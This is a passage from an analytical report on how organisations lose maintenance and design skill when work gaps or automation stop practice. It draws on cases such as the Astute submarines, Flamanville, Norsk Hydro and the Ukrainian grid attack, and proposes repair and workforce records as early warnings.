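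The dispute is largely about what counts as knowledge. NNSA may well have kept a recipe, but no recipe from the 1980s could have included an explanation of the impurity. Maintenance capacity includes the plant and the people as well as the paperwork, and by that definition NNSA clearly lost it.

### Britain's Astute submarines

For three decades Britain designed and built nuclear submarines steadily. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, built 23 of the 26 boats, and designers carried what they had learned from one class to the next. After the Cold War ended, the Royal Navy scaled back its plans for the next attack submarine, which became the Astute class, and the government cut its technical staff and handed much of their work to industry. *Learning from Experience* (2011), by the American research institute RAND, traces the consequences for Britain's Ministry of Defence.

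| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Barrow lays the keel of the last boat in the previous class, Vanguard, whose design is already years old |
| 1990s | Employment at Barrow falls from a peak of more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and the ministry's staff at the yard from about 50 to 4 |
| March 1997 | The ministry signs a £2.4 billion contract for three Astute boats |
| August 2002 | The programme proves to be more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget |
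| 2003 | About 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, begin to help |
| August 2010 | HMS *Astute* joins the Royal Navy |

In 2009 Britain's National Audit Office put the first boat's delay at 57 months and the contract's cost overrun at £1.35 billion, or 53 percent of the original price.

During the gap, Barrow had designed and built surface ships, including an oil tanker for the fleet. This kept some people employed, but the ships were much simpler than a nuclear submarine and competed with Astute for the remaining designers. Many suppliers had given up submarine work, so the yard could no longer buy much of the equipment that planners had expected to reuse from older classes. By the time it tested the first Astute boat, Barrow had not commissioned a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17.

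Most of the people who would have noticed these losses had also gone. On earlier submarine classes, ministry staff at the yard had monitored quality, cost and schedule. With only four of them left and a policy of "eyes on, hands off", the ministry did not find out how late the programme was until more than five years after signing the contract. The same could happen at a utility, where the senior technicians hold most of the skill and are also the best judges of whether their juniors have it.

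Barrow's headcount would have been misleading because it included people designing tankers. A count of those who had worked on a submarine design, by discipline and by date, would have been much better. RAND produced something close to this in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), eight years after the contract. It estimated that Britain needed about 200 specialists to keep its ability to design nuclear submarines, with about two dozen in some disciplines, such as marine engineering, and only a few in others. If the ministry had asked for such a count when it invited bids in 1994, it could have compared each bidder's staff with the need.

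A list of suppliers would have required similar care. In 2005 RAND reported that some non-nuclear suppliers had dropped out, but that the yard had found replacements or alternatives. In 2011 it reported that finding suitable suppliers had taken time and delayed the design. Both can be true, and a list naming a supplier for every component would not have shown the delay.

It is hard to say how much of the overrun came from lost skill, because much else went wrong. The ministry made GEC Marconi responsible for the design. The company had never designed a submarine, and its team worked in the south of England, far from the yard. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. Both sides expected new 3D design software to cut costs, but it raised them. During price negotiations, the allowance for unforeseen problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million. Construction began with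 very little of the design complete, and workers later had to rip out pipes and cables that the yard had installed early to earn milestone payments.

In 2005 RAND wrote that it would be difficult to separate the effect of the gap from these other influences. By 2011 it was confident that skills had atrophied and that this had made Astute slower and more expensive to build, but it still gave no figure for how much of the delay and added cost the gap had caused.

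RAND estimated that keeping a core of 200 people would cost perhaps £15 million a year, or £150 million over ten years. That is about a ninth of the overrun, so keeping the core would have paid for itself if it had prevented that much of it. This seems likely, given how many of the problems involved inexperience, but nobody has shown it.

The best evidence that missing skill mattered is that the design started to make progress with Electric Boat's help. Its staff set up the design software, worked on the detailed drawings and taught the yard to fit out hull sections more efficiently. But the ministry renegotiated the contract and took back much of its oversight in the same year, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the added skill. Britain was lucky to have an ally with the skill to spare. If a country's water utilities all lost the same skill at once, none of them could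 lend it to the others.

### A gap the US Navy saw coming

American designers had worked on one nuclear submarine after another since the 1950s. By 2007 the design of the Virginia class was winding down, with no successor due for perhaps six to eight years, and the Navy asked RAND what effects a gap in design work would have. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) summarises the answer, and a longer study from the same year gives the detail.

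For that study, RAND built a simulation of the workforce at the two shipyards that design submarines, Electric Boat and Newport News. RAND assumed that work on the next class would start in 2014 and take about 35 million hours over 15 years. The yards could keep only the designers their current work supported and recruit again later, or keep extra people through the gap.

At Electric Boat, letting designers and engineers go would make the next design take about three years longer. Keeping about 800 of them would avoid the delay and cost about 10 percent less overall, including their pay during the gap. At Newport News, the cheapest option was to keep about 1,050, which would save 36 percent. The savings would be larger if the gap were longer, reaching 28 to 31 percent at Electric Boat if design started in 2018.

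The cheapest option was to start the next design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, so that designers would have real work during the gap. This would save a further 17 percent at Electric Boat and 22 percent at Newport News. RAND acknowledged that a design that takes 20 years may be out of date by the time the first boat sails.

RAND also looked at which skills were most at risk. About a tenth of the technical skills required ten years of experience, so a yard that lost those people and noticed the mistake halfway through the gap could not have trained replacements in time. Age records suggested that some groups were at risk, such as the engineering support staff at Electric Boat, most of whom were over 50. Some skills, such as making a submarine quiet, hardly exist outside the industry, so a yard could not simply hire people who had them.

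These results are projections. RAND did not test anyone's skill but assumed that both yards had the skills they needed in 2007. It also took its workforce data from the yards, which stood to gain if the Navy paid to keep their staff. The cost at Electric Boat rose by more than 20 percent under pessimistic assumptions about hiring, productivity and departures.

By June 2010 the Navy planned to bring forward the design of its next ballistic-missile submarine to preserve the design workforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia (SSN-774) Class Attack Submarine Procurement* (2010). That submarine became the Columbia class, which is now under construction.

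The programme has still run late, and suppliers are one of the main reasons. RAND had asked 58 suppliers about their prospects and analysed 32 replies. Most expected no trouble keeping technical staff for the next ten years, but about half foresaw trouble after that. Eight firms showed signs of risk on more than one measure. RAND warned that stretching out the design work, the most promising remedy for the shipyards, would not help most suppliers. It recommended a full analysis of which suppliers needed support.

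Defense Daily later reported on a GAO review whose title refers to "an Atrophied Supplier Base". GAO (2024) found that construction of the first Columbia submarine had consistently missed its targets, partly because of late materials and design products, which the Navy had been trying to fix for years. It estimated delivery between October 2028 and February 2029. *Acceleration plan pulls first Columbia sub delivery back to 2028, 65% complete* (Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, 2026) reports that the Navy has since recovered some time, and that the boat was 65 percent complete in February 2026, with delivery due in 2028.

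The suppliers were surveyed only once, in 2007, when most of them felt secure. Asking them the same questions every two or three years would probably have shown when that changed.

Defense Daily reported that trouble with a new software design tool had also delayed construction of the American submarine Columbia. Electric Boat had kept far more of its designers than Barrow had, so part of Astute's software trouble would probably have happened even without a gap.

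### Flamanville and the Folz report

France decided on the last of its earlier series of reactors in the mid-1980s, as UARGA's *Résumé du rapport de Jean-Martin Folz* recounts, and connected the final one to the grid in 1999. In December 2007 the national utility, EDF, began building a new type of reactor, the EPR, at Flamanville in Normandy, and planned to start it in 2012. By July 2019 EDF did not expect to start it before the end of 2022, because inspectors had found faults in the work, according to OPECST's *Note à l'attention des membres de l'Office* (2019), a briefing for the French parliament's technology assessment office.

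By October 2019 the cost had more than tripled to €12.4 billion, including €1.5 billion to repair faulty welds, according to Space War's *Audit raps French energy giant EDF over nuclear project*. The reactor first supplied power to the grid in December 2024, twelve years after the planned start.

Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, audited the project, and the government published his findings on 28 October 2019. He gave nine explanations for the overrun, the last of which was a general loss of skills. The others included an unrealistic first estimate, the reactor's size and complexity, rules that kept changing, and poor relations with contractors.

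According to a government summary published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, workers poured the first concrete before engineers had finished enough of the design, so the builders had to change plans and redo work. The summary also says that the project had no strong management team of its own, that its managers were too far from the site, and that the whole industry had lost skills, especially in welding.

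Other official accounts also treat lost skill as one cause among several. The parliamentary office's report on its hearing about the welds, published by the Assemblée nationale, attributes the defects "in part" to some loss of industrial skills. Even so, the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, gave EDF a month to produce a plan that covered skills shortages, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*.

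The costs allow a rough check on this. If €12.4 billion was more than triple the original estimate, the overrun was more than €8.2 billion, and weld repairs made up less than a fifth of it. Lost skill may have added to the rest, for instance by making the original estimate unrealistic, but the weld repairs are the only cost that the evidence links directly to lost skill.

Comparison with other countries supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. An EPR that French industry helped to build at Olkiluoto in Finland was about a decade late. China started building two EPRs at Taishan after work began at Flamanville, and both were running by 2019, so the design could be built. China had the advantage of a workforce that was building many other reactors at the time, but it also had a different regulator and different managers, and its builders could learn from mistakes at the two European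 sites.

It is unclear when France's experts left. In UARGA's *Les cinq maux de l'EPR*, a former EDF plant director blames the nuclear group Areva's takeover of the reactor builder Framatome, after which Framatome's leading specialists left. The writer also complains that the Finnish project absorbed the competent people who remained. This is one insider's hostile opinion, but the loss it describes might not show up in staff numbers, since a firm can replace specialists one for one with people who have never built a reactor.

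Welding is easier to track than design because inspectors check nuclear welds individually. A yearly record of the share of welds that passed their first inspection, kept separately for the most demanding types, might have shown a decline well before 2007. Welders worked on France's existing reactors throughout, so there would have been welds to measure. But repairs to an old reactor may not include the kinds of weld that a new one needs. The same difficulty applies to France as a whole, which ran dozens of reactors while its ability to build one faded.

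### The losses that nobody investigated

GAO, RAND and Folz investigated because a project had gone badly wrong. Nobody opens an inquiry into lost abilities that were never needed again, or that an organisation quietly relearned in a few months, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often a loss does harm.

These cases are also a poor guide to warning signs. Suppose that 200 organisations close a production line and let the experts retire. Of these, 190 never need the ability again or recover it without much trouble, and ten have an expensive failure. Retirements will appear in all ten inquiries, but only 5 percent of the organisations whose experts retired had such a failure. A researcher who reads only the inquiries may therefore conclude that retirements are a more reliable warning than they are. These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the organisations that lost their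 experts without serious consequences.

The dates in such cases are misleading too. People discovered the loss of Fogbank expertise when the W76 programme began, which was when the warheads needed work. If the warheads had aged faster, NNSA would have started sooner, perhaps with several of the old experts still employed. The time between closing a plant and discovering the loss depends mostly on when someone needs the product, so it does not show how fast skill fades.

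In one case at NNSA, an ability lapsed and little harm followed. The B61 bomb contains a plastic that the agency had stopped making by the time it refurbished the weapon. Planners assumed that they could reuse the old plastic, until tests showed that it failed under certain conditions. NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better plastic but could not make one.

The conditions came from a 1960s requirement that the military no longer needed and dropped in March 2006. That made the old plastic acceptable, and NNSA recovered enough of it from other B61 bombs that it was dismantling. NNSA also had about two-thirds fewer bombs to refurbish than planned, and it finished on schedule in November 2008.

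Each bomb also cost almost twice as much as planned, and the refurbished weapons did not meet every objective. GAO blamed much of this on a rushed schedule and weak military oversight. But NNSA never had to relearn how to make the plastic, because it had a stock of the old material and the military relaxed the requirement. A record of who could still make each material would have raised an alarm for both Fogbank and the plastic, and the alarm for the plastic would have been false. To distinguish the two cases, NNSA would also have needed to record how much usable material it had and how much it would need.

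Mismanagement is the main alternative to lost knowledge as an explanation for the failures, and the two are hard to separate because an organisation that neglects its experts often neglects other things too. GAO noted that the Fogbank plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the year's delay in the programme. That is a good argument for blaming management, but the batches were bad because of the impurity, which would have caused trouble under any manager. Opening on time would have left another year to find it. In this case at least, lost knowledge made the recovery slow, and poor management left too little time for it.

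Most of the evidence also concerns building things rather than maintaining them. A shipyard's work stops when the orders stop, so a gap like Barrow's ten years without commissioning a submarine is easy to see. Crews at a working plant still get some practice from ordinary breakdowns, which should slow the loss of skill. But if software takes over the diagnosis, the crew stays as busy as before, and no last order or closing date marks when its practice at diagnosis ended.

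## Why reliability figures stay good while capacity falls

The figures that managers watch most closely record whether the service keeps running, and it can keep running after a crew has stopped diagnosing faults for itself. Electricity companies, for example, report how often the average customer loses power in a year and for how many minutes. These figures are lagging indicators of maintenance capacity because they change only when a fault gets past every protection the utility has. The staff are one protection among several, so the figures can improve for years while the staff get worse at dealing with faults.

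### Fewer outages, fewer people who could cope

The table uses invented numbers to compare a water utility before and after it buys a better AI monitoring system. Without prevention, the utility's equipment would develop 200 faults a year. Automation prevents or clears some of these, and the staff deal with the rest. Usually a spare pump or a second pipe keeps the water flowing while they work. A few faults have no such backup, and customers lose water unless someone finishes the repair quickly.

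| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faults a year | 200 | 200 |
| Automation prevents or clears | 100 | 180 |
| Spare equipment covers | 90 | 18 |
| Staff repair in time | 8 | 0.8 |
| Contractors repair in time | 0 | 0.6 |
| Outages a year | 2 | 0.6 |
| Outages a year with no automation and no contractors | 4 | 12 |

Outages have fallen by 70 percent, but the share of urgent faults that the staff can repair in time has halved, from 80 to 40 percent, because they now work on 20 faults a year instead of 100. Contractors make up part of the difference. The loss appears only in the last row, which nobody at the utility sees. Even the figure of 12 outages is probably too low, because a slower crew leaves each broken pump out of service for longer, so more faults would occur while the spare was already in use.

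*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls this capability masking. Managers see good output, infer that the machine has replaced the skill behind it, and hire fewer people. The paper distinguishes masking, a mistaken belief about the present, from erosion, the slower loss of skill that follows when managers act on that belief. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but the distinction is useful because a utility that corrected the mistake early would lose little capacity.

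When utilities share a contractor, only the contractor knows how many clients it has promised to help, so no single utility can tell whether there are enough crews for an emergency that affects many of them at once. Suppose one firm with three crews serves 30 small water systems. In a normal week perhaps one of them calls, and a crew arrives the next day, so each utility can truthfully report that it has expert help within a day. The attack in Minnesota in July 2026 hit more than 30 water systems at once. If a similar attack left each of the firm's 30 clients needing a crew for two days, the last would wait nearly three weeks, and Braham's tower holds two days of water. A regulator who added up the 30 emergency plans would count the same three crews 30 times.

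### Seven good years at an accounting firm

The clearest record of masking comes from office work. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied AccComp, their name for a firm of nearly 1,000 employees in Northern Europe. Its accountants kept the books on clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery. This work is hard because the country's accounting and tax rules treat the falling value of such assets differently, and the differences accumulate from year to year.

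In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and filled in the tax forms. The tax office had often sent questions about unclear or mistaken reports, but these almost stopped. The accountants checked the output less and less, although they remained legally responsible for it. One of them, with 15 years at the firm, saw no danger in relying on the software because "It worked!"

The firm did take precautions. It appointed one accountant to attend outside training and pass the knowledge on, and the software could explain its calculations. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, the firm encouraged but did not require the others to train, and nobody assessed the accountants' skills. The firm's only measure was the number of queries from the tax office, and by that measure they were doing better than ever.

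In 2015 managers withdrew the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. Its replacement had no equivalent function, and the one accountant with up-to-date knowledge left soon afterwards. Nothing seemed wrong for some months, until the tax office and clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. The accountants had not been recording the differences between the two sets of rules, because they did not know the software had done this for them. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker. The firm then made training compulsory, and the accountants worked through old client files to see how the software had reached its figures. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

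Two of the accountants had joined the team at about the time the software arrived, so part of what looked like forgetting was skill they had never fully learned. The evidence is also limited to 25 retrospective interviews, and nobody tested the accountants before, during or after those seven years. Still, it is clear enough that errors fell first, the skill then faded unnoticed, and outsiders found the loss months after the software was gone.

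There are few records of what happens after an organisation switches off an automated system. Frimpong (2026) points out in *AI Debris* that organisations often assume human ability will return by itself when they switch an AI system off. One of Frimpong's examples is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. Reporters explained in detail why the company dropped it, but almost nothing is public about how its recruiters worked afterwards. Other firms may have had an experience like AccComp's and kept quiet about it.

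### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

AccComp's managers say they did not foresee the loss. Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that an organisation might choose such a loss even if it foresaw it. They model an organisation whose staff look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker. In maintenance, the checker might be software that detects the sound of failing bearings, and the staff might be technicians who can also recognise them.

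The staff and the checker each contribute evidence, and the evidence adds up. The organisation allows a false alarm on 5 percent of sound items, which gives

*detection rate = Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)*

where K is the skill of the staff and C is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker is down. The 0.25 is what people would notice without specialist training, 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Skill follows the same rule as maintenance capacity. Each period 85 percent of it survives, and practice and training add to it.

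The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for. It foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from errors it misses. The checker is down a fifth of the time, in spells that last about eight periods on average. Gan and Gan compare three checkers that break down equally often but supply different amounts of evidence (C is 2.25, 6.25 or 16).

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
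|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are simulated results. Gan and Gan chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real organisation.

The formula shows why the organisation with the best checker lets its staff lose skill. In the simulation its staff have a skill of 0.48, compared with 5.12 with the weakest checker. Raising their skill to 5.12 would increase detection while the checker works from 99.3 to about 99.9 percent. The same increase with the weakest checker would raise detection from about 53 to 87 percent. Training costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the best checker does little of it. The extra skill would be very valuable during a breakdown, but the organisation expects breakdowns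 only a fifth of the time.

The choice is sensible by the organisation's own measures. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest, so a manager who tracks the yearly average would correctly see an improvement. During breakdowns alone, however, it misses 41.3 percent with the best checker and 23.0 percent with the weakest.

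The result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that skill and the checker are substitutes, so more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable, and a better tool of that kind could encourage training. The model also assumes that training takes effect in the next period, which is why detection recovers so quickly. At a utility whose trainees need four years, detection would stay near the low figure for longer. Finally, the model assumes that errors are no more common when the checker is down, but a botched software update could well disable the monitoring and cause faults at the same time.

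The assumption that the organisation bears all the harm is probably too favourable to utilities, since a town without water bears much of it. When Gan and Gan made the organisation bear only 30 percent of the harm, detection at the start of a breakdown fell from 50 to 23 percent with the intermediate checker.

The model covers finding faults but not repairing them, so it applies more to a technician's diagnosis than to the repairs. Within that limit, it suggests two cheap remedies. During a breakdown, staff can accept more false alarms, such as by sending crews to inspect equipment that is probably fine. Raising the false-alarm rate to 20 percent takes the worst figure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. The organisation could also commit in advance to detecting at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. This would add about 15 percent to its costs with the best checker and nothing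 with the other two.

### Waiting for a rare event

Experience may not show a utility whether its staff can still cope, because the events that would test them are rare. Suppose a plant needs its staff to restore it completely by hand once in ten years on average, and that these events occur at random. The chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/10), which is 61 percent for five years. A five-year record without a failed restoration is therefore the most likely outcome whether the staff are excellent or helpless.

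The plant would have to wait 30 years to have a 95 percent chance of at least one event. By then most of the people who were qualified at the start would have retired. The forty-person utility described earlier lost more than half its capacity in 12 years, and the chance of no such event in that time is 30 percent.

A single event is also weak evidence of a crew's ability. A crew that would manage only half of such restorations has an even chance of succeeding at the one it faces, and success would reassure its managers for another decade.

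Pooling the records of 100 similar plants would yield about ten manual restorations a year and cut the wait for a 95 percent chance of at least one from 30 years to under four months. It would also give analysts enough results to compare. Suppose the share of restorations that crews complete within a day has dropped from 90 to 70 percent. Among ten restorations, an analyst would expect one to be late if nothing had changed and three if capacity had dropped. An alarm that went off at three or more late restorations would catch the drop 62 percent of the time in one year, and would go off falsely in 7 percent of years. With three years of data and an alarm at six or more late restorations, the analyst would catch the drop 92 percent of the time with the same risk of a false alarm.

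However, pooled records describe only the group. In any one year about 90 of the 100 plants would have no event, so the analyst could not tell which of them had lost the ability. The plants would also need to be similar and to report smooth restorations as well as bad ones. The calculation assumes that events at different plants are independent. An attack like the one in Minnesota breaks that assumption, because it produces 30 events in one day and then perhaps none for years. Thirty plants calling the same contractor would also succeed or fail together.

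A utility also cannot tell from an AI tool's uptime percentage whether the outages are short or long. Two tools can each be down 20 percent of the time, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones. Gan and Gan found that long outages roughly double the value of a first unit of skill during a breakdown, compared with outages that come and go at random.

### Crews that had to work by hand

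Large emergencies sometimes test many people at once. On 19 March 2019 ransomware locked computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, and the company shut down its whole network. Most of its factories could keep running because Hydro had not connected production directly to that network. But the factories had lost their order books and customer lists, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, and some stopped.

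For most plants the problem was missing information. The largest, at Cressona in Pennsylvania, had more than 50,000 dies for shaping aluminium and no way of knowing which to use for which customer. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how managers set up old computers from a storeroom to print orders, which salespeople carried to the machines. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the computers had printed the entire order book, and the plant ran almost normally. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* reports that staff in Hamburg relied on a printed list of their 16,000 spare parts.

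In some places people had also lost the skill. Halvor Molland, a senior vice president at Hydro, told the Norwegian regulator's journal that some machines had become so automated that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back and offered to help. Hydro also found that it had removed too many of the manual controls, so even a skilled operator would have lacked the controls to run the machines by hand.

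It is unclear how much the retired employees mattered. Molland says they knew how to control the machines by hand. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes them as people who knew the old paper system, and BloombergQuint reports that those at Magnor, east of Oslo, helped to print and sort orders. Each account may be true of a different plant, but only Molland's involves a lost skill at the machines. Molland also thought newspaper headlines crediting the pensioners with saving the company went too far.

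Even so, Hydro was relying on retired operators, a reserve that appeared in none of its records. They were no longer on the payroll, and each year fewer of them would have been able to return. Production figures from before the attack could not have shown whether a plant's own staff could run the machines by hand or whether it depended on retirees.

The Ukrainian grid did better with older equipment. On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies and disabled the systems that operators used to control the network remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, by the security training institute SANS, reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The crews did this although the attack had also disrupted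 their telephones and made coordination harder, according to a 2025 case study by CyOTE, a programme at the US Idaho National Laboratory.

The crews succeeded because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era and the staff knew where to go and what to do. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks manually. A US Department of Homeland Security official told E&E News that manual control is also harder for a company whose network covers several states than for one whose staff are close together.

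Restoring power was also only the first part of the recovery. Two months later, ICS-CERT (2016), the department's team for industrial control systems, reported that all the affected companies were still running under constraints. People could keep the network going by hand for a while, but they had not yet repaired what the attackers had broken.

The outage would hardly have shown in national figures. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated its effect on the power system as low because it was short and reached a small share of the country's customers. Yearly outage minutes would not have revealed how skilled these crews were, or how the same attack would have gone at a company without manual controls.

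Some experts do not want the old controls back. One security strategist told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better defences would be "a step backward", and the head of Siemens in the United States argued that a smarter grid would prevent blackouts. Siemens sells grid equipment, but the argument is probably right about ordinary blackouts. Better yearly figures can still mask a loss of capacity, because the investment that improves them can also remove the controls and practice that crews need in the worst outages.

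### What repair records could show

Utilities repair things every week and keep records of the work, so they do not have to wait for an emergency to detect a loss of capacity. Five of these records should show the loss sooner than outage figures do.

| Record | Direction as capacity falls | What else could move it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance backlog | Up | Ageing equipment, budget freezes, new sensors that find more faults | The utility |
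| Repair time by fault type | Up, first for rare faults | Slow delivery of parts, distance, safety rules | The utility |
| Repeat failures | Up | Worn equipment, poor parts, better reporting | The utility |
| Share of repairs finished without the vendor or the AI tool | Down | Warranties, service contracts, rules that require the tool | The utility, its contractors and the AI supplier |
| Parts no longer made | Up | Age of the equipment, bulk purchases before production ends | The storeroom and the manufacturers |

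The case for using repair records is based on reasoning and a few examples, because the published studies of skill loss did not track those records at a utility while its maintenance capacity fell.

The maintenance backlog is the easiest measure to obtain and perhaps the least useful here. It is best counted in weeks of work for the available crew, so that it grows if the crew shrinks and the list of jobs stays the same. But if AI takes over diagnosis and planning, the backlog may shrink while skill declines. At the California grid operator, where AI agents now analyse outage requests, a queue of unreviewed requests would mostly be a measure of the software. A growing backlog is worth investigating, but a short one doesn't show that the staff could manage without help.

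Average repair time can mislead in either direction, because automation changes which faults are left for people. Suppose a crew repairs 80 easy faults that take an hour each and 20 hard ones that take ten hours each, for an average of 2.8 hours. If software clears the easy faults, the average rises to ten hours although nobody has become slower. Recording repair times separately for each type of fault removes this effect. It also helps to separate diagnosis time from time spent driving or waiting for parts, since diagnosis is the skill most at risk. In the Ukrainian case, a single recovery time would have combined circuit breakers that crews closed within hours with control equipment that still limited operations two months later.

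Repair times also show a loss of capacity well before outages do. Imagine a pumping station that has two pumps but needs only one, where the running pump breaks down about once a year. If each repair takes a week, the other pump will fail during a repair, causing an outage, about once in 52 years. If each repair takes four weeks, this will happen about once in 13 years. Even then, the station has about a 70 percent chance of going five years without an outage, down from 91 percent.

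A rise in repeat failures suggests that people are repairing symptoms rather than causes. The utility has to define a repeat failure in advance, for example as the same fault in the same machine within 90 days, or the count will depend on who fills in the form. The count is a weak measure for rare faults, which may not recur for years even after a poor repair. It also may not reveal a cause that nobody suspects, just as a log of Fogbank's bad batches would not have revealed the impurity.

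The share of repairs that staff finish without the vendor or the AI tool is probably the most informative of the five. It measures practice, which declines before skill does, so it should give early warning. At the Ringhals nuclear plant, the first field trials showed what share of the ultrasonic data the AI model left for the analysts, long before anyone could have tested whether they were getting worse at finding cracks.

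The same record can exaggerate the loss. If a warranty forbids staff to open a cabinet, their share of repairs on that equipment falls to zero, though they may still know what is inside. Staff can also have skills that their usual work doesn't reveal. At Magnor, Hydro had lost the software that ran the production line. The plant's electrician installed a copy from a similar plant in Denmark, and it worked well enough, although it was in Danish. A log of repairs by outsiders would not have shown that the electrician could do this. Finding out what people can do, beyond what they normally do, requires testing them without their usual help.

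The record is also hard to complete. Contractors' invoices show which repairs they made, and the AI supplier's logs may show which faults its tool diagnosed, but neither shows when a technician has asked an unapproved chatbot for help. The work order would need a box for recording this, and technicians would have to trust that an honest answer would not get them into trouble.

For parts, the useful figure is how many years the stock will last. If a storeroom holds six control boards of a discontinued type and the plant uses two a year, the plant has three years to find a substitute. A simple count of discontinued parts ignores the stock and would raise false alarms, as it would have for the plastic in the B61 bomb. Manufacturers know first when production will end, and a small utility may not hear until it places an order. Another check, suggested by Hydro's printed parts list in Hamburg,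 is whether storeroom staff could find a part with the computers off, which takes little effort to test.

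## What workforce data can reveal

Repair records change after a crew has begun to lose practice. Personnel records can give earlier warning, because employers know how old their staff are and how long a technician takes to train. But employers and governments mostly publish the total number of jobs and the share of staff near retirement, which don't show who can repair what.

### Measures that move early and late

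The table lists the warnings from earliest to latest, an order inferred from how long people take to train and to retire. "Qualified" means able to do the job alone.

| Measure | Rule | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Share able to retire | People who will meet the pension rules within five (or ten) years, including those who already do, divided by everyone in the job | Up to ten years before people go |
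| Apprenticeship starts | People who began training this year, by trade and level | One training period before the number of qualified people falls |
| Recruits per leaver | Trainees hired this year divided by qualified people who left | In the same year as starts, but erratic in small groups |
| Time to competence | Median time from a recruit's first day to doing a named task alone | When trainees begin to miss their intermediate tests |
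| Vacancy length | Median days from opening a post to the new person's first day, including posts still open | Early for trainee posts, late for experienced ones |
| Apprenticeship completions | People who qualified, divided by the number who started in the same class | As the number of qualified people changes |
| People able to do each critical task | A named list for each task | When the loss happens, unless the employer projects the list forward |

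The share of staff eligible to retire gives the longest notice of departures, but many people who can retire stay on. The best published data on this come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026-2030*, its first published staffing plan for the technicians who repair air traffic control equipment. Of every 100 technicians who become eligible, 15 retire in the first year, 51 within five years and 84 within ten. An employer with similar records can estimate next year's retirements by multiplying the number of staff in each year of eligibility by the proportion who usually retire at that stage, then adding up the results.

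The share of workers eligible to retire also looks better after many experienced workers have already left. At FreeState Electric Cooperative in Kansas, at least 40 percent of employees have retired since 2017, and another 15 percent will become eligible over the next decade, according to *Survey*, an article on the website of America's electric cooperatives. Many of the replacements must be fairly new and less experienced than the people who retired, so the 15 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks.

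The ratio of recruits to leavers has to allow for trainees who drop out. About 15 percent of the FAA's trainees do, so to keep its numbers steady the agency needs about 1.18 recruits (1 ÷ 0.85) for each qualified person who leaves. A completion rate should compare the people who qualify with the class they started in. Suppose a trade took on 100 apprentices four years ago and 60 this year, and 80 of the original 100 have just qualified. The completion rate is 80 percent. Dividing the 80 by this year's 60 starts gives 133 percent, which is above 100 only because recruitment has fallen.

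Vacancy length can mislead in the opposite direction. If an employer counts only posts it has filled, its average leaves out the ones it cannot fill. A post that managers abolish does not count as a vacancy. The forty-person utility that cut its intake from four recruits a year to one would have had no vacancies while it lost capacity.

The time a recruit needs to become competent depends on the skills the job requires. The FAA's plan gives an average of two years for a trainee to become fully certified, but elsewhere it gives about two years to learn at least one system and "even longer" to become certified on several. *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports from official data that American plumbers usually serve an apprenticeship of four to five years. An employer that plans around the shortest figure will start hiring too late. Training can also take longer as experienced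 staff leave, because fewer people are free to supervise trainees and sign off their work.

### Air traffic control equipment

The FAA's technicians maintain about 74,000 pieces of equipment, some designed in the 1960s. The agency has published enough data on these technicians to trace a dip in their recruitment over several years.

| Fiscal year (to September) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
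|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 107 | 236 | 439 | 416 | 559 | 721 |
| Left | 346 | 465 | 444 | 337 | 451 | 421 |
| Recruits per leaver | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Total staff at year end | 5,503 | 5,274 | 5,269 | 5,348 | 5,456 | 5,756 |

The leavers here include trainees who dropped out, 46 of them in 2025. If we exclude those trainees and assume that 15 percent of the new recruits will also drop out, the 2025 ratio falls from 1.24 to about 1.17.

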